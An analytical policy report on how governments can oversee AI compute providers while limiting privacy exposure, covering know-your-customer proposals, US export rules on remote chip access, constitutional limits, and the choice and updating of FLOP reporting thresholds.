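# Data-minimizing and privacy-preserving designs for the oversight of AI compute providers

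## How governments oversee AI compute providers, and what privacy is at stake

Governments can learn about the largest AI training runs by overseeing compute providers, the companies that rent out or operate the chips on which others train or run AI models. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially updates a model. Most proposals would require providers to identify their biggest customers, keep certain records about them and report some of what they find. But providers also serve individuals, small businesses, large corporations and government agencies that have nothing to do with advanced AI, and an overly broad requirement would expose information about all of them to the regulator. The requirement therefore needs to be narrow while still allowing regulators to find the training runs that matter.

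### Compute and the size of a training run

"Compute" is the field's word for computing power and the hardware that delivers it. A model learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights, and nearly all of the work consists of multiplications and additions. Researchers count these as floating-point operations, or FLOP. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of the hardware, and the two relate as distance does to speed:

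total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s of each chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, and that President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a developer would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days to reach it, with the chips achieving 34 percent of their peak speed. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, well over the threshold. About 38,000 chips would be enough to reach it in 90 days, and a single chip at the same efficiency would need more than 9,000 years.

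Large training runs need tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, so developers have mostly put the chips in one place and connected them with very fast networks. Few organizations can pay for that. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) reports that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, and cites an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Many developers rent compute instead of building their own, from a small number of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Chips are also easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. Inspectors can find and count them, and their owners can refuse access to them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

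A compute provider is a useful witness because it is independent of the developer, but this independence is missing for some of the largest training runs. Google trains models in its own data centers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have had close financial ties to the clouds they use. Heim and colleagues count in-house computing as compute provision, since a company could otherwise escape the rules by calling its usage internal. They also concede that a provider and a developer with shared interests have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

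### From customer checks to four roles

Egan and Heim took their model from banking's know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a bank to verify its customers' identities and examine risky customers more closely. In 2023, no such duty applied to American cloud companies selling advanced AI computing. US export controls already barred shipments of the most capable chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips over the internet. That trade has since grown large. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal in which the Chinese company Tencent gained access to 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips through a Japanese cloud provider.

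Under the proposed scheme, a provider would track each customer's total compute use. Before a customer passed a set threshold, the provider would verify the company and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), keep records, and report to the government any customer that matched an official high-risk profile. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than a ban on chip sales. A provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment, but nobody can recall a chip after it has been exported.

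They also argued that the scheme does not require sacrificing privacy, because providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into total FLOP without looking at anyone's code or data. The argument is sound for code and data but less convincing for personal information. The paper's list of possible requirements includes the home address, date and place of birth, nationality and government identification number of key personnel and every beneficial owner. Its possible warning signs include internet addresses in a country of concern and heavy data traffic to or from one.

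Five months later Heim and colleagues widened the idea into four roles that a provider could play.

- **Securer.** The provider protects models, training data and other confidential material against theft and sabotage, with locks and guards as well as firewalls and access controls.
- **Record keeper.** It collects and keeps high-level information about who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards or a government can follow broad trends.
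- **Verifier.** It actively checks something: that a customer is who it claims to be, or that a workload declared as several small training runs is not one large one.
- **Enforcer.** It limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules, for instance one that has not notified the government of a run above the legal line.

Reporting to the government is separate from all four. In many cases, they write, a provider should keep its records internally and release them only under existing legal authority such as a warrant, reporting proactively only in cases like a very large training run. A record that stays with the provider exposes the customer far less than a copy in a government database.

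Providers can also perform some of these roles better than others. Heim and colleagues rated keeping records and closing accounts as highly feasible. They judged providers' security adequate against opportunistic attackers but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. This also makes record keeping riskier, because those hackers could steal any additional files that a provider keeps for the regulator.

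In late 2026, US policymakers are treating customer checks mainly as a tool of export control. The Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule for cloud companies in 2024. Since November 19, 2026, another rule has required licenses for advanced chips used in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Data centers must also investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). In Congress, the House has passed a bill that would treat remote access as an export, which Tan describes, and another proposal would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse,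 according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

### What a provider sees

Providers already hold much of the information these roles require, because they need it to bill customers, keep machines running and catch fraud. The table uses the categories Heim and colleagues compiled from providers' privacy policies and from conversations with companies in the industry.

| Kind of information | Examples | Does the provider normally have it? |
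|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet address, device identifiers | Yes, though customers can falsify much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips ordered, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly alter it |
| Readings from the cluster (the linked machines) | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance |
| Readings from individual machines | How busy the chips' cores and memory are | Some providers collect it |
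| Contents of the work | Code, training data, training settings | No |

Billing data alone sets an upper limit on the size of any run. If the chips a customer rented could perform at most 10^25 operations in the rental period, no single run on them can have been larger. To tell whether the customer was training a model, serving one to the public or simulating the weather, the provider also needs readings from the machines, and even these give only indirect evidence.

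Providers do not normally look at a finished model's weights, or at the customer's code and data, even when these are stored on the provider's disks. They commit not to look at customer data without permission unless they must do so to keep the system healthy or comply with the law. Tan notes that cloud companies generally deny monitoring their users' workloads, in part to protect privacy, but have the technical capability to do so. For many customers, the protection is therefore a contract and the provider's internal controls, which a government could order the provider to override. Confidential computing is meant to add a technical limit by having the chip itself shield code and data from the machine's operator.

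Even metadata that contains no code can be sensitive. Heim and colleagues caution that some of it could expose details of the customer's data. Patterns in the traffic between machines, for example, depend on how the developer has divided the model among the chips, which is engineering knowledge a competitor would want.

### Four interests under one word

Discussions of compute oversight tend to use "privacy" for several concerns held by different parties, and a safeguard that addresses one concern may not address another.

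*Personal data* is information about identifiable people, such as a director's passport number or login records that show where and when an engineer works. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects this information and places far fewer constraints on data about companies. Heim and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring because the customers in question are a limited number of corporations, but identifying a corporation's owners still requires collecting data about people.

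Oversight records can reveal firms' *trade secrets* even if they contain no personal names. A rival that knows how many chips a training run uses and when it starts and ends can infer how large the next model will be and roughly when to expect it. That rival may be the compute provider itself, since several large cloud companies also develop AI models. If providers pooled their records to catch a customer who had split one run among them, they would be sharing commercially sensitive information about their clients, which could raise antitrust problems.

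Everyone who uses a cloud has an interest in *freedom from general surveillance*, including people whose records hold nothing sensitive. They could lose the assurance that the state does not keep a running record of ordinary computing. The risk grows when an agency can reuse records for a purpose other than the one they were gathered for. Tan reports an argument that Chinese companies should be allowed to keep renting American computing power because US intelligence agencies may be able to observe them there. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act permits collection from US cloud providers on foreigners abroad. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the government used that act to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Foreign customers therefore have some reason to doubt that a new reporting duty would serve only AI safety, even if they are told so.

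*A state's reliance on foreign clouds* can give other governments power over it. When its ministries and companies run on American or Chinese infrastructure, another government may be able to demand their data or shut them out. The United States passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after struggling to obtain data that American providers stored abroad, and China's 2017 intelligence law obliges Chinese companies to assist the state's intelligence work when directed. The EU's top court has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States because they failed to protect Europeans' rights. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report a customer in an allied country to that country's own government, which would then share some information with the US government. This might ease concerns about foreign access to data, but neither this arrangement nor careful handling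 of records would change who can switch off the service.

### What data minimization can limit

Data minimization means collecting, sharing and keeping only the data that a stated purpose requires. The GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. In compute oversight, the principle has to cover company data too, because much of the sensitive information about a training run concerns a firm rather than a person. The purpose must also be narrow enough to exclude some data. A regulator that only needs to learn which customers are training models above 10^26 operations has no need for most records about most customers, whereas a purpose as broad as "monitor AI risks" could justify collecting almost any data.

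Rules can apply data minimization at four points. Take, for example, a record of a customer's monthly chip-hours. A limit on *collection* would stop the provider from recording the figure. A limit on *sharing* would have the provider keep the figure and tell the regulator only that a customer had crossed a set threshold. A limit on *retention* would require both to delete what they hold after a fixed time. A limit on *use* would let the regulator check the figure against the developer's own report but not pass it to a tax office or an intelligence agency.

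Limiting the collection of chip-hours does almost nothing to protect privacy, because the provider needs them to bill the customer. The same is true of much of the data in the table above, so most of the protection for that data has to come from rules on sharing, retention and use. Those rules are harder to check from outside, because a customer can see what information it had to submit but not who later read it. Limits on collection are more useful for the identity documents of owners and directors. A provider may have no business reason to ask for a shareholder's home address, and if the law does not require it, the provider need not collect it.

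## Deciding which customer records are needed

To apply data minimization, a regulator first has to list the questions it needs answered. For large training runs, the main questions are whether one is under way, who is behind it, where it is taking place and whether it meets the rules. The rule's designer then looks for the least information that answers each question. Often this is a conclusion the provider can draw from its own records, so the records can stay with the provider.

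The table does this for a rule that applies above a set amount of compute. "Who is behind it" has three rows because it can mean who the customer is, which company controls the customer, or only whether the rule covers them.

| Question | Least data that answers it | What the data reveals beyond its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Is a large run under way? | A statement that one customer's use has passed the threshold | That somebody is training a large model, and roughly since when |
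| How large is it? | Total operations, rounded to the nearest power of ten | The approximate cost; an exact figure would help a rival estimate the model's size |
| Who is the customer? | Legal name and one contact at the company | The company's plans, and where the contact works |
| Who controls the customer? | Name of the ultimate parent company | Business ties the customer may not have made public; a list of individual owners would expose private people |
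| Does the rule cover this customer? | One fact, such as the parent's home country | Very little |
| Where is the run? | Country of the data center | Very little; a street address would help a thief or saboteur |
| Does the run meet the rules? | Confirmation that the developer has filed the required notice or holds a license | Very little; code, training data or weights would reveal almost everything |

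A provider can use billing data to check how much compute each account uses, and it needs to ask who is behind a run only after it has found a large one. If a rule requires identity checks first, the provider has to collect identity records on every customer but will use only a handful of them.

A regulator that receives only a "yes" or "no" cannot check whether the provider calculated the answer correctly or reported it honestly. It therefore needs the power to inspect the underlying records in particular cases, which would still expose far fewer customers than routinely receiving copies of all records.

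### The 2024 proposal

The most detailed American draft of such a rule started with customers' identities. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published it in January 2024 to carry out two presidential orders. According to the bureau's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the January 2021 order dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers for an attack and then quickly move to others. The October 2023 order on AI added reporting on foreign customers who train large models.

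Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), US companies that rent out servers would have had to run a customer identification program. Before opening an account, the provider had to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner was anyone who exercised substantial control over the customer or held at least 25 percent of it. If all of them were US persons, the rest of the rule did not apply. From foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, the provider had to obtain:

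- the legal name, and for a company every name under which it did business;
- an address, and the locations from which the customer would use the service;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, account number or cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and telephone contact;
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access.

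Providers also had to make their foreign resellers collect the same information.

The rule required these details however much computing the customer bought, even for free trials and small virtual servers. A foreign company that rented eight H100 chips for a year and ran them at 34 percent of their peak speed would perform about 9 × 10^22 operations, roughly a thousandth of 10^26, but would still have to supply the same details as the developer of one of the world's largest models. Covering small customers makes some sense against hackers, who need little computing power, but it does not help to find large training runs. The rule would also have made some providers collect more information. In an earlier round of comments, companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security that their practices varied but that they normally required an email address and a payment method.

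The proposal would have greatly expanded collection while limiting routine sharing. Most of these files would have stayed with the provider, which would have had to restrict access to them and release them to investigators on a lawful request. The department would have received a yearly certification that described the program, gave the number of customers and listed details of foreign accounts that the provider had not yet verified.

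That limit no longer applied once a foreign customer trained a large enough model. The provider then had 15 days to send the department a report with nearly the whole identity list, including payment details and the log of IP addresses. The report also had to give the training run's estimated number of operations, its expected start and completion dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the model's weights. It had to list security incidents from the previous four years that had led to unauthorized access to weights or source code.

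Much of this exceeds the minimum data listed in the table. A customer that spends tens of millions of dollars on computing will normally have a contract with the provider, so a card number adds little to the names of the company and its parent. The IP log is more intrusive because it can show where and when individual employees work. Its stated purpose was to verify who controlled the account. The provider could do this itself and report only that it had done so. The size and dates of the run are more useful to a regulator, but a competitor would also want them.

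After any report, the department could also go beyond the listed fields and request more information about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security," and the text set no limit on the kind of data. Governments can revise such lists later, too. In banking, the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau proposed three changes in November 2026 to the rules on collecting information about the owners of business accounts. They concern owners' immigration status and how often banks collect the information, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

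The proposal allowed exemptions from the identification program but not from the training-run reports. To qualify, a provider needed an approved anti-abuse program that monitored accounts for warning signs, such as unusual activity, and responded to them. The department would also consider whether the provider had volunteered forensic information to law enforcement and joined an industry group working on privacy-preserving data sharing. A provider could therefore avoid collecting identity records by monitoring its customers more closely, which may not improve privacy.

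The department has not finalized the 2024 proposal. President Trump's revocation of the 2023 order ended the mandate for the training-run reports, but the identification program is based on the 2021 order from his first term. The November 2026 rule on remote access amends the export-control regulations and does not change the 2024 proposal.

### Why a capability trigger needs more data

The training-run reports had no numerical threshold. A provider had to file one when it had "knowledge" of a transaction that could lead to a foreign person training a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Those capabilities ranged from finding software vulnerabilities to generating disinformation. The department left the technical conditions to be set in later interpretive rules.

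A provider can calculate from its invoices how much compute a customer used, but not what the resulting model can do. Two customers who each rent 20,000 of the same chips for the same three months leave nearly identical billing records, even if one trains a model to attack computer networks and the other trains one to predict protein structures. To tell them apart, the provider would have to examine the training data, the code or the model's behavior. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that for this reason the proposal went further than other compute rules.

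Even with full access, the provider might not know in time whether a model qualifies, since developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it. In one example in the U.S. Department of Commerce text, a company realizes after training has begun that the model will qualify. That company was training the model for a client and could observe it directly, which a provider that only rents out chips cannot do.

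The department could have solved this problem by writing a compute figure into the interpretive rules. Lu notes that the 2023 order had called for a compute threshold. The provider's test would then have been a calculation, and the capability wording would have explained the rule's purpose.

However, compute is an imperfect guide to danger because some harmful models need little of it. Lu describes a tradeoff between what regulators can measure easily and what tracks the risk most closely. Regulators can reduce this tradeoff by having the provider report large runs and then asking the developer about the model's capabilities. The developer already has the model and can test it, so the provider doesn't need to open anyone's files.

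### What the US Constitution allows

Much of Lu's constitutional analysis also depends on the distinction between usage and content. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, but it gives usage figures little protection because of the third-party doctrine, which holds that people cannot expect privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the phone numbers a suspect had dialed, because he had given them to the phone company. Several appeals courts have treated IP addresses the same way. Lu expects the doctrine to cover records of compute purchases and usage too, so a duty to report them would probably survive a Fourth Amendment challenge.

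Encrypted content has a better claim to protection. Customers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google can hold their own encryption keys and use confidential computing. Lu compares this to locking a briefcase, which courts have accepted as grounds for expecting privacy. The third-party doctrine also has limits. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected location records held by a phone company, partly because people cannot take part in modern life without carrying a phone. Lu argues that cloud storage is becoming similarly hard to avoid.

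A provider that examines customer data for its own reasons does not violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts only the government and those acting as its agents. Courts have generally found that companies scanning for child sexual abuse images are not government agents, because the law requires them to report what they find but does not require them to search. A duty to inspect training data would be different, because the large providers are not known to do this now and could hardly claim an independent business reason for starting.

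The First Amendment protects companies against compelled speech. Courts are lenient when the government requires a business to disclose uncontroversial facts that are not unduly burdensome to provide. Chip counts and running times fit that description. A provider's opinion on whether a model could help hackers may not, and a requirement to disclose it would then face a stricter test. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption software would compel speech, because code can express ideas and the software would contradict the provider's public promises of privacy. A requirement to build a general backdoor would probably fail, since it would expose all customers to find a few.

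The argument about decryption software is the least settled. In 2016 Apple raised a similar objection to an FBI demand for help with a locked iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before the courts resolved the question. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that performs a function, and the court that issued the best-known ruling that code is speech later withdrew it. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption cannot by itself create a reasonable expectation of privacy, because it resembles translating a text into another language.

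Lu's conclusion that the 2024 proposal would not have made providers into government agents is also open to question. Lu reasons that providers would have had to report only the training runs they knew about. But the yearly certification would have required them to describe their tools and procedures for detecting such runs, which would have put them under some pressure to have those tools.

The analysis also does not distinguish foreign from domestic customers when it discusses the Fourth Amendment, although the training-run reports concerned only foreign ones. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect a nonresident foreigner's property abroad from a search by American agents. That case did not involve data on American servers, but a foreign company with no presence in the United States would have an uncertain Fourth Amendment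 claim at best. The provider's own First Amendment claim does not depend on whether its customer is foreign.

The third-party doctrine matters most for the design of oversight because it leaves payment details, login times and chip counts with little constitutional protection, even though they can contain personal data and trade secrets. A court might decide that a long record of every login is more like the location history in *Carpenter* than like a single IP address, but a designer cannot rely on that, so the rule itself has to limit what the government receives.

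### Asking for one attribute

Some regulatory questions concern a single attribute of a customer rather than its full identity. The November 2026 rule on remote access, for example, depends on the country where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A provider could report "parent headquartered in Japan" and leave out the names of directors, telephone numbers and payment details. The regulator would need the rest only if it had reason to doubt the report.

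This reduces what the regulator receives more than what the provider collects. Somebody still has to trace the customer's ownership, possibly through several holding companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires "robust due diligence" on ownership. A provider that has done this may hold a detailed chart of the customer's owners, even if it passes on only the name of a country. Deleting the chart would protect the owners' privacy but make the reported country harder to audit.

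The 2024 proposal shows how an attribute check can turn into a general identity check. The attribute was a yes-or-no question, whether the customer is a US person. But the provider would have had to use reasonable diligence to establish the "true identity" of anyone who claimed to be one, so American customers would have had to identify themselves to show that a rule about foreigners did not apply to them.

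To protect themselves, companies may also collect more than the government requires. Morrison Foerster explains that the license requirement in the 2026 rule depends on what a seller knows about the use of its chips. This gives sellers a reason to ask about their buyers' customers. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia requires smaller cloud companies to submit lists of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and with chips in short supply it may have commercial reasons for wanting the lists. If the export rule did contribute, a private supplier is collecting customers' full identities because of a rule that tests only one attribute. A regulator could reduce the pressure to over-collect by stating what evidence is sufficient,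 such as an extract from a company register and a signed declaration from the customer.

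## Setting a compute threshold and reporting only when it is crossed

Besides asking for fewer details about each customer, a regulator can limit how many customers it learns about by setting a compute threshold, an amount of computation or computing capacity above which a legal duty applies. Under crossing-only reporting, a provider tells the regulator about a customer only once that customer's computing passes the threshold.

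The alternative is a standing record, which covers every customer in some category. For example, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires applicants for certain chip export licenses to list remote users if they or their parent companies are in China, Russia or any of six other countries, regardless of how much computing those users rent.

### Metering everyone, reporting a few

A provider cannot know in advance which customers will cross the threshold, so it has to keep a running total for every customer. It converts the chip-hours on each bill into operations, using a fixed rate for each type of chip, and adds them to the customer's total. It then drops any use older than the look-back window, the period over which jobs count together. If the total passes the threshold, the provider files a report.

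Crossing-only reporting reduces the data that leaves the provider, but not the data the provider collects. Suppose a provider has 50,000 customers and four of them cross the threshold in a year. Crossing-only reporting would put four files in a government database. A standing register would put all 50,000 there, where officials could browse them, hackers could steal them and other agencies could ask for them.

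Unlike billing, metering for a threshold requires the provider to add together all of a company's accounts, including those held through subsidiaries. Investigating who owns every account would bring back identity checks for every customer. The provider could instead count each account separately at first and look into ownership only when an account reaches, say, a hundredth of the threshold. A customer could still split a run among many small accounts or several providers, which is a weakness of any threshold.

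A regulator that receives no reports also cannot tell whether no customer has crossed the threshold or the provider's meter does not work. The provider could sign a statement each quarter that no customers crossed the threshold beyond those already reported. The statement would reveal almost nothing about the other customers, and the provider could be punished if it were false. Auditors could test the meter on sample accounts at the provider's premises without taking copies of the data.

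The date of a report reveals something about a developer's computing capacity, even if the report includes no other details. If a rival learned that a developer passed 10^25 operations on March 1 and 10^26 on June 1, it could work out that the developer was using the equivalent of about 28,000 H100s. A rule with one threshold reveals less than a rule with several, and reporting in quarterly batches makes the dates less precise.

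The one real advantage of standing records is that if a small model turns out to be dangerous, investigators can look up who trained it, even though the run never reached the threshold. Most of this advantage remains if the provider keeps the records and investigators request them case by case, as long as the provider has not yet deleted them.

### Total operations or capacity

Lawmakers can set a cumulative threshold on the total operations used to train a model, however long training takes, or a capacity threshold on the computing power a customer can use at one time. President Biden's 2023 order set both, at 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. The second figure is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s.

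A provider knows a customer's capacity from the contract on the first day. With a capacity threshold, the provider therefore needs no running total or look-back window, and the regulator learns of a large cluster before a model is trained on it. But capacity does not account for time, so a customer that rents a cluster for one afternoon looks the same as one that keeps it for a year.

Cumulative operations correspond more closely to what a model can do, but the total may not cross the threshold until training is nearly over. A law can require the report earlier, once a crossing is foreseeable, but the report then discloses a company's plans instead of its past activity, and competitors would value the plans more.

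### The thresholds in force

Three laws show how differently governments have set the line. The last column translates each threshold into H100 chips.

| Law | Threshold | Whom it binds | What a crossing triggers | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP in training | The model's developer | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 2,900 for 100 days |
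| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations in training | The model's developer | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework if the developer is large | 29,000 for 100 days |
| US remote-access rule of November 2026 | Access to more than 12,000,000 TPP for companies from certain countries | Chip exporters and data-center owners or operators | A license requirement | 760 at any one time |

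An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours, or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At the 34 percent that Heim and colleagues assumed, it would take about 34,000 chips over the same period. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million and a run of 10^25 about $14 million.

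In the EU law, "provider" means the developer of the model, not the supplier of computing power. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities," which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward the total, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management but requires them to disclose it, and has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

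None of the three laws requires a compute provider to report that a customer has passed a FLOP threshold. In the EU and California, the developer has to count its own operations and report that it has passed the threshold. A reporting duty on compute providers would add a second, independent source of this information.

### The US rule of November 2026

The US rule reaches data-center operators by regulating the chips they use. Until it took effect, American export controls did not treat renting computing power as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security took that position in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the new rule, which narrows this exception, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them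 to give covered companies more than 12,000,000 TPP.

Total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's capacity, is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that the government never enforced and has now rescinded, is consistent with this figure. It allotted many countries 790,000,000 TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 TPP each. The new limit of 12,000,000 TPP therefore corresponds to about 760 H100s.

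In 100 days, 760 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 useful operations, roughly a quarter of the EU threshold and a fortieth of California's. In a year they would perform 9.6 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. Tencent's deal for access to 15,000 chips in Japan covered about 20 times the limit, even if each chip was no faster than an H100.

Counting in TPP rather than FLOP also means that the provider does not need to know which number format a customer uses. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit operations, but its TPP is the same for both. A customer using 8-bit arithmetic could reach 10^26 operations in half the time on the same chips. A provider that bills by the hour does not know the format, so its estimate of total operations can be wrong by a factor of two.

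Whether the license requirement applies depends on three further tests.

The limit applies to a single data center or to several linked ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers count as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with 400 H100s for a Chinese customer at each of two such sites would exceed the limit. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing power for covered customers from the rest.

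A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts. The test depends on where the headquarters are, so an operator can apply it without records of where employees log in.

The license requirement applies if the supplier has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to look, so a supplier gains nothing by not asking. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, if a data center starts serving covered companies above the limit after the chips arrive, its owner or operator has to obtain a license. Data centers that were already doing so have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, 2026.

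The bureau's introduction to the rule refers in some places to "an entity" and in others to "companies," which leaves unclear whether covered customers count separately or together. An operator can ignore any customer with fewer than 760 H100s if each counts separately, but ten Chinese startups with 100 chips each would exceed the limit if they count together.

Even on the stricter reading, the threshold does not require operators to check the ownership of every customer. A data center with fewer than 760 H100s and no links to others cannot exceed it. A larger one could check its biggest customers first and stop once the remaining customers together have access to less than 12,000,000 TPP. Operators may still check further because of other export rules or because they fear appearing not to have looked.

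The rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. This exempts a large and fairly harmless group of users, but the operator must ask what the chips are for, which cannot be determined from a capacity figure. The rule also combines its threshold with a standing report. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes monthly reports as a condition for exempting US-headquartered companies from a separate license requirement for chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

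### A high threshold or a low one

A high threshold is better for privacy. Few organizations can rent 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and those few have lawyers to protect their interests. If the threshold were 10^25 with a look-back window of one year, any customer that kept about 800 H100s busy throughout the year would cross it. Many of these customers may be running a chatbot or a scientific simulation rather than training a model, and the provider would have to either report them all or find out what they are doing.

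The case against a high threshold is that it misses capable models, and the evidence for this has become much stronger. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some took considerably less. McCandlish described these models as "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities," according to a discussion on the forum LessWrong that quotes part of his post. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that he later clarified that the totals include the training after the initial phase.

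McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that the 10^26 threshold, used alone, had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. The statement covers only one company, and "most" leaves room for larger models. A reply in the LessWrong discussion notes that Anthropic's biggest models may well exceed 10^26. But a reporting rule fails if it misses even a few of the models it is meant to catch, and a provider that reported only crossings of 10^26 could have left some of the leading models of 2026 unreported.

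Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, and its draft federal bill uses that figure. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Politico obtained the confidential draft and that a company spokesperson defended its "sensible policies."

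David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In an October 17 post, quoted in part in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." On November 30 he added that 10^25 is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. Smaller companies would bear costs that rich ones can absorb more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

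McCandlish's figures weaken part of this argument. If some frontier models needed less than 10^26 FLOP, then 10^27 describes the largest runs, not the minimum for a leading model. Sacks's point about cost is stronger. McCandlish replied in effect that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and would have more models between the two thresholds. But a company that already has a compliance department can add another model cheaply, while a startup has to build the department. A revenue test like California's would address Sacks's concern better than moving the FLOP threshold, if it defines "large" narrowly.

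The dispute is about duties on developers, and the threshold for a compute provider's report can be different. A report costs the customer little money, so Sacks's objection applies only weakly, though the customer does lose some confidentiality. A regulator could set the reporting threshold at 10^25 and use the reports to decide which developers to ask about their models. Heavier duties could begin at a higher threshold or depend on tests of the model. The reports at 10^25 could contain little more than a company's name and confirmation that its use passed the threshold.

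### Keeping the threshold current

Lawmakers have to decide what a compute threshold is for before they decide how to update it. A regulator that wants to watch only the leading companies has to raise the threshold over time, because chips get cheaper and each year more companies can afford 10^25 operations. If the concern is a particular danger, the threshold has to fall, because algorithms improve and a model of a given ability needs fewer operations each year.

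In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend using a compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because improving algorithms make it increasingly hard to tie a FLOP figure to a fixed level of ability. They also propose regular reviews by regulators and expert groups. Their study is one of several that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and does not state the Commission's position. They acknowledge that the link between compute and ability has weakened as developers generate training data with other models and let models reason for longer when they answer, but they still regard training compute as the best available measure before a model's release.

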